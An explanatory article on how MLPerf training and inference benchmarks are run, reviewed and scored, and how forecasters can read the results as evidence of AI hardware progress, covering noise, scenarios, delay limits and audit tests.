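# MLPerf Training and Inference Benchmarks as Evidence of AI Hardware Progress

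## What MLPerf is and how a round of results is produced

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train artificial intelligence (AI) models and how fast they run the trained models. The industry consortium MLCommons publishes the results in numbered rounds, such as Training v6.1 in November 2026. Chip makers quote the scores in their marketing, and people who forecast AI progress use them to estimate how quickly the hardware is improving.

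Forecasters need to know how much of a drop in benchmark time comes from better chips, because times also fall when a system uses more chips or better software. Sometimes a halved time does mean that the chips are about twice as good. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 of its new Vera Rubin chips reached the quality target on a language model called DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes, against 8.03 minutes for 1,024 chips of its previous GB300 generation. But *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that, in the same round, going from 256 Vera Rubin chips to 1,024 cut the time from 16 minutes to about four. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect of software by comparing the first two rounds, which were six months apart and ran on unchanged hardware. The best results for 16-chip systems improved by a factor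 of 1.3 on average, even though MLPerf had raised several of the quality targets in between.

### Basic terms

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of data through the model and correcting its errors. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests. Both consist mostly of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. An accelerator is a processor built for that arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA or AMD or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. Each submitter decides what counts as one accelerator in its results. A node is a single server, including its accelerators, ordinary host processors, memory and network cards. Large systems link hundreds or thousands of nodes.

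The number format determines how many bits represent each number in a calculation, such as eight in FP8 and four in FP4. With fewer bits, a chip can do more operations per second and has less data to move, but rounding errors are larger. Mattson and colleagues note that some formats never match the accuracy of full-precision training. In the June 2026 round, GB300 systems trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the earlier GB200 systems at equal scale. 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026) lists NVIDIA's four-bit format among the main reasons, along with more memory and a higher power limit.

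A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the word or word fragment that a language model handles at one step. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026). That is under 6%, so the total parameter count of such a model is a poor guide to how much arithmetic it needs.

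### Where MLPerf came from and who runs it

MLPerf began in 2018, modeled on two older consortia, neither of which had a test for machine learning. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) had written shared tests for Unix servers, and the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) had written them for transaction processing and databases.

Several benchmarks preceded MLPerf, and Mattson and colleagues explain what they found missing in each. DeepBench, from the Chinese company Baidu, timed single low-level operations. It took few resources to run and allowed fair comparisons, but a chip can be fast at isolated operations and slow at a whole job, in which data also has to pass through preprocessing and from layer to layer. Fathom ran complete models from a wide range of applications and measured throughput, the amount of data a system processes per second. It ignored accuracy,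 so a shortcut that sped up every step but ruined the model would have looked like progress. DAWNBench, from Stanford, addressed this by timing training up to a set accuracy. It also let entrants change the model and the training method, which made it hard to tell how much of a faster result was due to the chip. MLPerf combined Fathom's range of applications with DAWNBench's measure of time to a set accuracy, and added rules on what entrants may change.

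Companies that sell chips were involved from the start. The founding paper has authors from Google, Intel, NVIDIA and Cerebras as well as from Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley. MLCommons (2026) reports over 125 members and affiliates. Its Training working group, which writes the benchmarks, rules and reference code, has one chair from Meta and one from NVIDIA (MLCommons, *MLPerf Training*).

The inference suite followed in 2019, according to the conference slides for *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). MLCommons has since added suites for phones, personal computers, cars, storage systems, very small devices and scientific supercomputing. There is also Endpoints, which covers AI agents and posts some provisional results before peer review. Most of the evidence on datacenter chips comes from two suites, Training and Inference: Datacenter. The latest inference round,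 also numbered v6.1, came out in September 2026 (HardverFokusz.hu, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026).

### How a round runs

Preparation starts about seven months before the submission deadline. Under the rules MLPerf used around Training v4.0, the working group first decides how many benchmarks it can handle, then which areas to add or drop, with at most two additions per round. A task force drafts each new benchmark, which must then be approved by an advisory board meant to bring in opinion from outside the submitting companies. The choice of model freezes 20 weeks before the deadline, so even a new benchmark uses a model that is at least four and a half months old at submission. The reference convergence points are due 12 weeks before the deadline. These record how much data the reference code needs to reach the quality target, and reviewers use them to catch entries that converge suspiciously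 fast.

The reference code is a working program that defines the model and the training procedure. It is not optimized for speed, and Mattson and colleagues warn against using it to judge performance. Because TPUs and GPUs need different code, submitters rewrite it for their own machines, and MLPerf requires each version to be mathematically equivalent to the reference.

A submission contains a description of the system, the code, the scripts that run it and the logs of every run. In MLPerf's example schedule, everything is due at 1 p.m. on a Friday. Half an hour later, all submitters receive a summary of everyone's results and start to inspect their competitors' work.

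Each submitter must review at least one other entry. Pairings follow a ranking by number of results, so large submitters review other large submitters. An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. Every submitter has a seat on the review committee, which tries to reach "grudging consensus" (the rules' term) and otherwise votes, with one vote per organization. Members may vote on objections to their own entries. If a vote ties and no neutral chair is available, a random number generator decides. Two thirds of the submitters can exclude an entry or set a rule aside.

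Rival engineers are well placed to review entries because they know the tricks and have a strong incentive to look for them. However, they mainly want to catch entries that are too fast, and have little reason to point out that an entry is slower than the hardware allows. The training rules help counter this by letting submitters adopt a competitor's hyperparameters (settings such as the amount of data per training step) and resubmit, with no other changes. Mattson and colleagues found that this improved several entries in the first two rounds.

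Submitters can also withdraw results until the Wednesday of the third week, which is 19 days after the deadline and well after they have seen everyone else's scores. A published round therefore partly reflects which results submitters chose to show. The committee's deliberations are confidential, and MLCommons later deletes the private repository that held the entries, so outsiders have no record of what was withdrawn.

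MLCommons publishes the results a week later, with code and logs open to anyone. Submitters may add a short statement, which is best read as advertising. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) collects these statements under a notice that they do not reflect the consortium's views.

Scores that went through review count as verified. A company may also publish later runs, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require it to label them unverified whenever it compares them with other results. In Training v1.1, for example, Dell ran out of time to update its single-server result on a speech recognition benchmark, so the official table still lists 105.6 minutes for that server. Dell later reported an unverified time of 77.31 minutes, which is 27% less. Dell did update its two-server result before the deadline, so comparing the two official results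 overstates the speedup from adding the second server.

Results can also change after they are verified. Any MLCommons member may challenge a published score if the entry broke the rules and correcting it would lower its performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the complaint, and if it passes, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest. The results pages for both suites, MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* and MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* for datacenter inference, link to a change log of modified and invalidated results. Old press releases will not include those corrections, so the log is worth checking before using their figures in a trend.

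### Divisions and availability categories

Every entry belongs to a division, which determines how much the submitter may change. The closed division is for comparing systems, so a closed training entry must use a model mathematically equivalent to the reference, with the same starting values, optimizer and data order, and submitters may adjust only listed hyperparameters. They may still choose the number format, so a closed comparison between two chips can include a gain from using fewer bits. In the open division, submitters may change the model or the training method and must keep only the data set and the quality measure, so a well-engineered open result can still provide almost no evidence about the chip. Datacenter inference has a third division, network, in which requests reach the system over a network connection.

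A separate label records whether the system is publicly available. The conditions below also come from the MLPerf rules of the v4.0 period.

- **Available.** By the submission date the system must have a price, public evidence that it is on sale or for rent, and at least one outside customer who has received or rented it. Other customers must be able to get it within a reasonable time. The software has to be available too, though a beta release counts if its optimizations will go into an official one.
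- **Preview.** The system does not qualify yet, but the submitter commits to entering it as available by the next round, or by the first round after 140 days if that is later. It must then perform at least as well, allowing for noise, or MLPerf marks the preview result invalid. Software that new hardware needs may be unfinished.
- **Research, development or internal (RDI).** This covers everything else, including prototypes and chips that a company keeps for itself. Their components cannot return as available until the round after next or until 221 days have passed, whichever is longer.

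A result's availability category matters when plotting a trend over time, because a preview score can be published months before customers can buy the chip, and an RDI score may never correspond to a product. Mixing the categories makes some chips appear earlier, relative to their release, than others.

### One row of the results

The fastest DeepSeek-V3 result of the June 2026 training round came from CoreWeave, a cloud company. These are its main entries, from NVIDIA and 快科技:

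| ID | Submitter | System | Accelerator and count | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0-0005 | CoreWeave | GB300 NVL72 | NVIDIA GB300, 8,192 | DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2.02 minutes |

The ID gives the round and then the entry number, and is the quickest way to check a company's claim against the official table. The submitter is whoever entered the result, and need not be the chip's maker. Google (2026) published ten results in Training v6.1, some on its own TPUs and some on NVIDIA GPUs. The system column gives a general description, such as NVL72, which is a rack that joins 72 GPUs. The accelerator column gives the type of chip and the total number in the system. The count matters a great deal here. NVIDIA's GB300 entry in the following round took 8.03 minutes with 1,024 GPUs, while CoreWeave used eight times as many and finished about four times as fast.

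The benchmark column names the task, and the result is the time to train in minutes, averaged over several runs. Inference tables give speeds instead, with a separate figure for each scenario (the pattern in which requests arrive). A full row can hold one submitter's results on several benchmarks, all using the same hardware and software. It also lists the programming framework and main hardware library in a software column, and links to the system details and code. Open-division rows may add the model used and the submitter's notes.

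The processor column is easy to misread. MLCommons uses it for the type and number of CPUs in systems where CPUs do most of the AI work, but elsewhere "processor" can mean the host chip. A table of early inference winners in IEEE Spectrum's *These Might Be the Fastest and Most Efficient AI Systems Around* lists an Intel Xeon as the processor for a Dell server whose ten NVIDIA A100 accelerators appear only in the system name.

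MLPerf does not combine the benchmarks into an overall score. Mattson and colleagues explain that a combined score needs weights, and no set of weights suits every user. They add that the score loses meaning when benchmarks are skipped, which submitters may do because a model does not suit their chip or the size of their system. Training v6.1 illustrates both problems. NVIDIA reports that Vera Rubin is 2 times as fast per GPU as GB300 on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.4 times as fast on the recommendation benchmark. Equal weights across all seven benchmarks give about 1.6, a figure that suits neither a company training large language models nor one training recommenders. Only NVIDIA's platforms had results on all seven benchmarks, so an overall score could not have compared them with a competitor's.

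## How a training score is measured

A training score is the number of minutes a system takes to train a given model to a fixed level of quality. Apart from the time spent checking quality, it works out as

*time to train = samples needed to reach the target ÷ samples processed per second*

where a sample is one training example, such as an image or a fixed-length piece of text. The second quantity is throughput, and a few minutes of running would be enough to estimate it. MLPerf does not use it as the score because many ways of raising throughput also raise the number of samples needed.

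### Why throughput is not enough

Batch size is the most common example. A system adjusts the model after each batch of samples, and large systems need large batches so that every chip has work to do. However, a larger batch means fewer adjustments for the same amount of data, so the model usually needs more data. Mattson and colleagues report that ResNet-50, an image classifier in the first round, reached the target accuracy in about 64 epochs, or passes through the training data, with batches of about 4,000 images. With batches of about 16,000, it could need more than 80 epochs, which meant about 30% more computation. If a system with four times the throughput has to use the larger batch, it finishes only about 3.1 times as fast.

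The difference can be much larger. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) compared small and large official entries from the same MLPerf round. On the Transformer translation model, 24 servers had 10.9 times the throughput of one server but trained only 3.6 times as fast, because they needed about three times as many passes through the data. On ResNet-50, 80 servers had 28.2 times the throughput and trained 21.6 times as fast.

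Lower precision can cause the same problem. One current benchmark fine-tunes Llama 2 70B, which means it trains an existing language model further, to summarize government reports. AMD's engineers could not reach the target using only FP4, a four-bit format, according to Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*. They used FP4 for most of the run and then switched to FP8 to recover the lost accuracy. FP4 worked for the whole run on another benchmark, which trains a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, from random weights. FP4 throughput would therefore be a fair guide to AMD's speed on the second benchmark but would overstate it on the first.

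### Quality targets

The target has to be high enough to expose harmful shortcuts, and it has to be at a point where results are reasonably repeatable. MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for benchmark designers, recommends a point just after the bend in the learning curve. Before the bend, quality rises quickly and erratically. Much later, the curve is so flat that a tiny difference in quality means a large difference in the data needed. According to the guide, targets should be as close to the state of the art as possible, but designers can lower them to keep runs affordable. The guide's expected time for a typical benchmark is about seven days on one GPU, though some take far longer.

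For language models, the target is usually a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so training stops once the loss is low enough. The target is 3.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, but these numbers are not comparable because the two benchmarks split text into tokens differently. MLCommons chose an unfamiliar way of splitting text for the 405B model so that the model, which Meta had already trained, would still have something to learn. MLCommons lists the Llama 2 70B target as a loss of 0.925, although AMD's instructions for reproducing its results label it a ROUGE-2 score, a measure of summary quality for which higher is better.

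Targets sometimes change between rounds. In the second round, MLPerf raised the ResNet-50 target from 74.9% to 75.9% accuracy and made two other targets harder. HPCwire (2019) notes that this lengthened training times, so a direct comparison with the first round understates progress on those benchmarks.

Engineers could also tune a model so closely to the test data that it passes the target but does worse on new data. Coleman and colleagues checked for this by collecting 2,864 new images from Flickr. A ResNet-50 trained with an optimized entry from MLPerf's first round classified 77.6% of them correctly, against 77.4% for a standard pretrained version. Translation models also did about as well as the reference versions on unseen text.

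### What the clock includes

Under the rules that Mattson and colleagues describe, timing begins when the system first touches any training or validation data. Validation data are the samples held back from training to check the model's quality. The clock stops when the model reaches the target on them. The rules leave out three kinds of preparation:

- **System initialization**, such as running diagnostics on each node. This depends on how the owner manages the cluster and has little to do with how fast the system trains.
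- **Model creation**, up to 20 minutes. Some software compiles the model before training, and on a large system this could take longer than the benchmark itself. In a long commercial run it would hardly matter. The cap discourages compilation methods that would be too expensive in practice.
- **Data reformatting** that an owner would do once and reuse, such as converting image files. Submitters may not move work that belongs to training into this stage, for example by saving different crops of each image in advance.

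The clock started earlier in the first round than in the second. HPCwire reports that the later start lowered times in the second round, especially on large systems. Part of the software gains between those rounds therefore came from the rule change.

Current entries record the start and end of timing in a log. NVIDIA gives an example from Training v5.0 in which untimed initialization and warm-up took 149 seconds and the timed run took 91 seconds, for a result of 1.524 minutes. AMD's v6.0 entries also ran an untimed warm-up, during which the software compiled its code, and then reset the model so that it kept nothing it had learned.

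Quality checks during training usually count toward the measured time. MLCommons aims to keep them to about 5% of the run, but if checks are too far apart, a model that just misses the target has to train much longer before the next one. On the former GPT-3 benchmark, the working group settled on a check every 24,576 samples. The checks made up about 8% of the run, and training for one extra interval added about 4% to the data needed. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator, checks were so slow that the group moved them outside the timed part.

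Software faults can also make checks slow. While preparing for the November 2025 round, AMD found that each check was taking 15 minutes because too many processes were loading the data. Using fewer processes cut the time to three minutes, as Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2025) report in *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission*. A score based only on training throughput would not have reflected this delay.

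### Repeat runs and averaging

Two runs on the same system with the same settings can take different amounts of time because training starts from random parameters and processes the data in a random order. The order in which chips add numbers can also change the rounding, which slightly alters the course of training.

Most of the variation between runs is in how much data the model needs. Coleman and colleagues found that the time per epoch varied by less than 3% in the largest entries they examined. The 24-server Transformer entry took 56.2 seconds per epoch, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, but it needed 7.2 epochs, with a standard deviation of 2.1.

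MLPerf deals with this by requiring several runs. The numbers below come from Mattson and colleagues for v0.5, the MLCommons guide for v5.1, and Dell Technologies' *Performance of Dell Servers Running with NVIDIA Accelerators on MLPerf™ Training v2.0* and *Dell Server Performance Using the MLPerf™ Training v3.0 Benchmark*. A dash means the round had no such benchmark.

| Benchmark | v0.5 (2018) | v2.0 | v3.0 | v5.1 (2025) |
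|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Medical image segmentation | – | 40 | 40 | – |
| Recommendation | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Largest language model | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| Other language models | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Medical segmentation needed 40 runs because its data set was very small and its results varied a lot. The largest language models need only three because each run is so expensive.

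The score is the average time of the runs left after dropping the fastest and slowest. For example, if five runs take 20.4, 21.0, 21.3, 21.9 and 24.8 minutes (invented times), dropping 20.4 and 24.8 leaves three runs with an average of 21.4 minutes. A plain average of all five would be 21.9 minutes, about 2% higher because of the one slow run. When there are ten runs, the score averages the middle eight. Llama 3.1 405B has only three runs, so its score is the middle time.

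The ten runs must be consecutive, so submitters cannot select only their luckiest attempts (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result*).

Coleman and colleagues judged the measure to be fairly stable, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average). For seven official MLPerf entries, it ranged from 0.2% to 13.8%, with six below 7%, and every run reached the required accuracy. When the researchers reran leading DAWNBench entries, the coefficient went up to 12.2%, and some entries reached the required accuracy in only three or four of five attempts.

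Their upper limit of 14% has an exception, which they mention only in a table caption. Transformer entries on several accelerators varied more, and the figures above for the 24-server entry imply a variation of about 29%. Even so, a single run is nearly always enough to tell apart two systems when one is twice as fast as the other, though differences of 5% or 10% need more care.

### How large a difference has to be

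MLCommons puts the remaining error in a published score at very roughly 2.5% either way for imaging benchmarks and 5% for the others. With a 5% error, two equally fast systems will appear to differ by about 10.5% (1.05 ÷ 0.95) if one score is 5% too low and the other is 5% too high. The two errors are unlikely to be both that large and in opposite directions. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 7%. For imaging benchmarks, the same calculations give 5% and 3.5%. A reasonable rule for a language benchmark is to treat a gap under 7% as a tie and a gap over 10% as real.

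Readers can do better than this because MLCommons has published how much reference runs vary on each benchmark. Let *s* be the standard deviation of a single run. The average of eight runs has a standard deviation of *s*/√8, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*/√8, or *s*/2. Chance alone produces a difference of more than twice that only about 5% of the time. So two entries on a ten-run benchmark should differ by at least *s* before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On a three-run benchmark, where the score is the middle value, they should differ by about 1.9*s*.

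The table applies this to the v5.1 reference runs. The last column assumes that submitters' runs vary as much as the reference runs did and follow a roughly normal distribution.

| Benchmark | Batch size | Average samples needed | Variation (*s*) | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,152 | 313,344 | 3.7% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4,608 | 488,448 | 3.2% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 161,587 | 2.8% | 3% |
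| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 345,907 | 7.2% | 7% |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 8 | 3,187 | 9.7% | 10% |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 128 | 11,290 | 7.7% | 8% |
| Flux.1 image generation | 512 | 7.17 million | 3.0% | 3% |
| Flux.1 image generation | 4,096 | 15.35 million | 3.3% | 3% |

In June 2026 AMD reported a difference of about 5% between its MI355X and NVIDIA's B200 on both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 70B. The difference is well within the noise on Llama 2 70B. On Llama 3.1 8B it is probably real, but only just, because the reference runs varied by 4.0% at AMD's batch size of 32. In the November 2025 round, the MI355X finished Llama 2 70B in 10.18 minutes, compared with 11.145 minutes for NVIDIA's GB200 in the previous round, both using FP8. The NVIDIA time is 9.5% longer, which is borderline because a gap on this benchmark must be about that large to exceed the noise.

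The table also shows that larger batches still require more data. Llama 3.1 405B needs 56% more samples at the larger batch size, and Llama 2 70B needs 3.5 times as many.

### Which settings may change

Even in the closed division, a system with 8 chips and one with 8,000 cannot sensibly use the same batch size. MLPerf therefore lets submitters change the batch size and a few related hyperparameters, mainly the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, submitters can change only the batch size, the learning rate and the number of warm-up samples, over which the learning rate rises to its full value. The list is short because searching for good settings takes a lot of computing, and a longer list would favor companies that can run bigger searches.

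Changes to the list of allowed training methods can affect the results. In the second round, MLPerf allowed LARS, a training method for ResNet-50 that works better with very large batches. This helped submitters use much larger systems. Across the benchmarks, the number of chips used for the fastest result rose by an average factor of 5.5 in six months.

Submitters who miss a good setting can still borrow one from a competitor during review. Mattson and colleagues found that borrowed settings worked across GPUs, TPUs and CPUs, and across different number formats and software. Most of the borrowing was between systems of similar size, and settings work less well on systems of a different size. NVIDIA tunes a separate configuration for each system size and warns that a configuration tuned for one size may perform worse on another.

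### The reference convergence check

The reference convergence points set a lower limit on how much data an entry should need. For each benchmark, the working group runs the reference code at three or more batch sizes, with at least twice as many runs as a submission requires. A program then compares each entry with the reference runs.

AMD's Llama 3.1 8B entry in Training v6.0, for example, passed the convergence check. Of the 20 reference runs at its batch size, nine reached the target after 172,032 samples, ten after 184,320 and one after 196,608. Those are consecutive quality checks, so no values fall between them. Without the fastest and slowest runs, the reference average is 178,859 samples. Entries could converge up to 3% faster than that, so the minimum was 173,650. AMD's runs averaged 185,856 samples, which is above the minimum.

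A hypothetical entry that averages 170,000 samples and 80 minutes would fall below the minimum and fail. MLCommons adjusts such results to the amount of data it expects, so it would multiply the time by 178,859 ÷ 170,000, or 1.052, for a score of 84.2 minutes.

There is no matching correction for an entry that converges slowly. AMD's entry used 3.9% more data than the reference average, and its score of 86.84 minutes includes the extra time. The public logs record both time and samples, so anyone who wants to compare the hardware alone can remove this effect by calculating throughput. One of AMD's runs processed 184,320 samples in 5,178 seconds, or 35.6 samples per second. Calculating this rate for two entries shows how much of the gap between their scores comes from throughput and how much comes from the amount of data each needed.

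## How an inference score is measured

An inference benchmark runs a model that is already trained, so the score can be throughput rather than the time taken to reach a quality target. But a system can raise its throughput by giving worse answers or by making each user wait longer. MLPerf therefore sets a minimum accuracy for every model and, in tests that imitate a live service, a maximum delay.

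### The load generator

The load generator, or LoadGen, is an MLPerf program that sends requests to a system and times the answers. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes how a run works. LoadGen first has the system load samples of the test data into memory. During this untimed stage, the system may also compile its code, warm up and convert the inputs to a convenient form. Once the system signals that it is ready, LoadGen sends requests in a set pattern and logs the timings. It then calculates the statistics and marks the run as valid or invalid. Submitters write the code that runs the model, but LoadGen measures the performance and can check whether anyone has altered its source code.

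Submitters must run every entry in two modes. In accuracy mode, the system works through the whole data set and a script grades the answers. In performance mode, LoadGen times the system on as many samples as the measurement requires and does not normally grade the answers.

AMD's instructions for reproducing an entry from Inference v6.0, the April 2026 round, include an example result. In a performance run of Llama 2 70B on MI355X accelerators, LoadGen measured 354.41 completed requests, or 100,282 tokens, per second. It then confirmed that the run was long enough, had enough requests and met the delay limits.

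### Scenarios

Each scenario, or pattern of requests, has its own metric, as MLCommons sets out on its results page.

| Scenario | How requests arrive | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single stream | One at a time, each after the previous answer | Time within which 90% of answers arrive |
| Multistream, up to v1.1 | In groups, at fixed intervals | Largest group the system can handle in time |
| Multistream, from v2.0 | In groups of eight, each after the previous group is finished | Time within which 99% of groups are finished |
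| Server | One at a time, at random moments | Highest average request rate within the delay limit |
| Interactive | As in server, with tighter limits | As in server |
| Offline | All at once | Throughput |

The single stream and multistream scenarios mostly represent devices such as phones and cars. MLPerf changed the multistream metric in v2.0, so a trend line should not join results from before and after that change. Most datacenter benchmarks use the server and offline scenarios, and MLPerf later added interactive tests for some language models. For language models, submitters usually quote server, offline and interactive results in tokens per second.

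The offline scenario is the easiest to do well in because the system has all the work from the start, can process it in any order and can keep every chip busy. In the server scenario, requests follow a Poisson distribution, so they arrive independently and sometimes bunch together. If 100 requests arrive per second on average, there will be 120 or more in about 3% of seconds. A system needs spare capacity to handle those bursts on time, and it cannot always wait to collect an efficient batch.

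The submitter chooses the request rate for a server run, but the run is invalid if too many answers are late, however high its throughput. When Red Hat tested GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 3.4 seconds for a first token, exceeding the 3-second limit. An automated search for better software settings cut the 3.4 seconds to 2.1.

Checking that 99% of answers are on time takes many requests. Reddi and colleagues use the formula for the size of an opinion poll:

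*requests = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²*

Here *p* is 0.99, the margin is 0.0005 and *z* is 2.576, the value for 99% confidence. The formula gives 262,742 requests, which MLPerf rounds up to 270,336. Large language models take far longer per request, so MLPerf requires fewer. The interactive test of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, needs only 4,388, which by the same formula gives a margin of about 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.05.

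### Delay limits for language models

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so MLPerf limits two delays. Time to first token (TTFT) is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between the tokens after that. An answer of *n* tokens therefore takes

*total time = TTFT + (n − 1) × TPOT*

The limits below apply to the 99th percentile, so 99% of the measured delays must be within them. MLCommons (2026) gives the v6.0 limits for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The limits for the Llama models are from v5.1. NVIDIA is the source for the interactive test of Llama 3.1 405B, and MLCommons is the source for the rest.

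| Model | Scenario | TTFT limit | TPOT limit | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2 s | 80 ms | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms | 66.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Server | 3 s | 80 ms | 12.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Interactive | 2 s | 15 ms | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Server | 6 s | 175 ms | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Interactive | 4.5 s | 80 ms | 12.5 |
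| Llama 2 70B | Server | 2 s | 200 ms | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Interactive | 0.45 s | 40 ms | 25 |

The average answer in the GPT-OSS speed test is 1,250 tokens long. At the latency limits, an answer of that length would take 103 seconds in the server scenario and 21 seconds in the interactive one. The speed required in the interactive scenario varies by model. For example, Llama 3.1 405B doesn't have to produce tokens any faster in its interactive test than DeepSeek-R1 does in its server test.

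The TPOT limit has a large effect on the score because a tight limit forces the system to serve fewer users at a time. For each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If it is serving many users at once, one read helps produce a token for each of them, so total throughput is high. But each step then takes longer, and every user waits longer for the next token. NVIDIA explains that when a tight limit reduces the number of users, memory speed largely determines performance and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Interactive scores therefore depend more on memory speed than offline scores do, while offline scores depend more on arithmetic speed.

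### Accuracy targets and permitted optimizations

In the closed division, most models must keep at least 99% of the accuracy of a reference version that runs at higher precision. The reference accuracy is 76.46% for ResNet-50, so an entry needs about 75.70%, and 81.91% for DeepSeek-R1, so an entry needs 81.09%. Some benchmarks also have a stricter version that requires 99.9% of the reference accuracy, and comparisons should keep the two versions separate. Reddi and colleagues point out that losing 1% of accuracy to halve the cost is sensible for sorting cat photos but risky for detecting pedestrians.

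Accuracy above the target does not raise the score, so submitters have a strong incentive to use the fewest bits that still meet it. The number formats approved for the first round ranged from four-bit integers to 32-bit floating point. By April 2025, according to AIwire's *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference* (2025), hardware makers were turning to FP4, a four-bit floating-point format, to meet the demand for generative AI. MLPerf provides a small data set for calibrating the conversion to a smaller format, but submitters may not retrain the model to recover lost accuracy.

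Submitters have a lot of freedom in how they run the model. They may rearrange data in memory, merge operations, replace a function with a close approximation, process requests out of order and vary the batch size during a run. The original rules ban pruning (removing parameters) and any trick that exploits the test data or the predictable sequence of requests.

Those rules also ban storing answers for reuse, although real services do this, as Google Translate does for phrases like "I love you". Reddi and colleagues explain that the benefit varies too much between applications to model fairly, and that a large system could store the answers to the whole test set.

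The DeepSeek-R1 interactive test permits speculative decoding, in which a small add-on to the model guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them together. This is faster than producing the tokens one by one. The speedup depends on how many guesses are right, so a submitter could gain a lot by training a better add-on. To prevent this, MLCommons requires submitters to use the official DeepSeek add-on with three guessing steps and no further training.

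### Audit tests

Since LoadGen does not normally check answers in performance mode, a dishonest submitter could run an accurate version of the model for the accuracy test and a faster, less accurate one for the speed test. One of MLPerf's audit tests therefore records a random selection of answers during a timed run and compares them with those from accuracy mode. Other tests send duplicate requests to detect stored answers, or change the random seed to check whether the system depends on a particular sequence. In the first round, 595 of the more than 600 results passed the audit tests.

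GPT-OSS 120B needed new audit tests because it was the first MLPerf inference benchmark to use different data for speed and accuracy. In the speed test, the model summarizes medical articles with little reasoning. In the accuracy test, it is given hard problems in mathematics, science and programming and set to reason at length. One audit test runs the science questions on the system in its performance configuration. Another requires the average answer length in the speed test to be within 10% of the reference, because a model that stops early has less work to do.

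Readers can sometimes check the average answer length. AMD's figures for Llama 2 70B give 283 tokens per answer (100,282 ÷ 354.41). That is 96% of the reference average of 294.45, which meets the rules' requirement of more than 90%.

### How much the scenario changes the score

NVIDIA's results for DeepSeek-R1 in v6.0 differ by a factor of ten between scenarios.

| Scenario | Tokens per second | Share of offline score | System |
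|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 2,494,310 | 100% | 288 GB300 GPUs |
| Server | 1,555,110 | 62% | 288 GB300 GPUs |
| Interactive | 250,634 | 10% | Not stated |

The offline and server scores come from the same entry, 6.0-0076, which linked four racks of 72 GPUs each. The delay limit and random arrivals therefore reduced that system's throughput by 38%. NVIDIA lists the interactive score among its best results, which come from seven entries, and does not connect it to this entry. It is therefore not safe to conclude that tighter limits reduced the 288-GPU system's throughput by 90%.

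The interactive result per GPU depends heavily on the size of the system. If the result also used 288 GPUs, each produced 870 tokens per second, about a sixth of the 5,400 in the server scenario. If it used a single rack of 72, each produced 3,481, or 43% of the 8,064 tokens per second per GPU that NVIDIA reports for its GB300 racks in the server scenario. Interpreting the interactive score therefore requires the accelerator count from the official table.

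NVIDIA's GPT-OSS figures also suggest that the list combines results from different systems. The server score, 1,096,770 tokens per second, is 5% higher than the offline score. On one well-tuned system, the offline score should be at least as high as the server score, because the offline test has no delay limit.

No standard factor converts an offline score into a server score. The server score was 62% of the offline score on four linked racks and 82% in NVIDIA's per-GPU figures for GB300 racks, up from 50% six months earlier, before a round of software improvements. Someone who compared an old chip's server score with a new chip's offline score could therefore find a gain of 22%, or even 100%, when the new chip was no faster.

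The scenario can also affect which chip looks better. The Decoder reports that in AMD's comparison of its MI355X with NVIDIA's B200 on Llama 2 70B, the two chips were equally fast offline, but the MI355X reached 97% of the B200's speed in the server scenario and 119% in the interactive one. The Decoder adds that each chipmaker highlights the scenarios that suit it.

MLCommons permits comparisons only between results for the same benchmark and scenario, from compatible versions. A company must also state any difference in division, availability category or number of chips. These rules are sensible for forecasters too. The best way to estimate progress is to calculate a separate gain for each scenario and report the range. The offline gain is the better guide for bulk work, such as processing documents overnight, and the interactive gain is better for services where people are waiting for a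 response.

### MLPerf Endpoints

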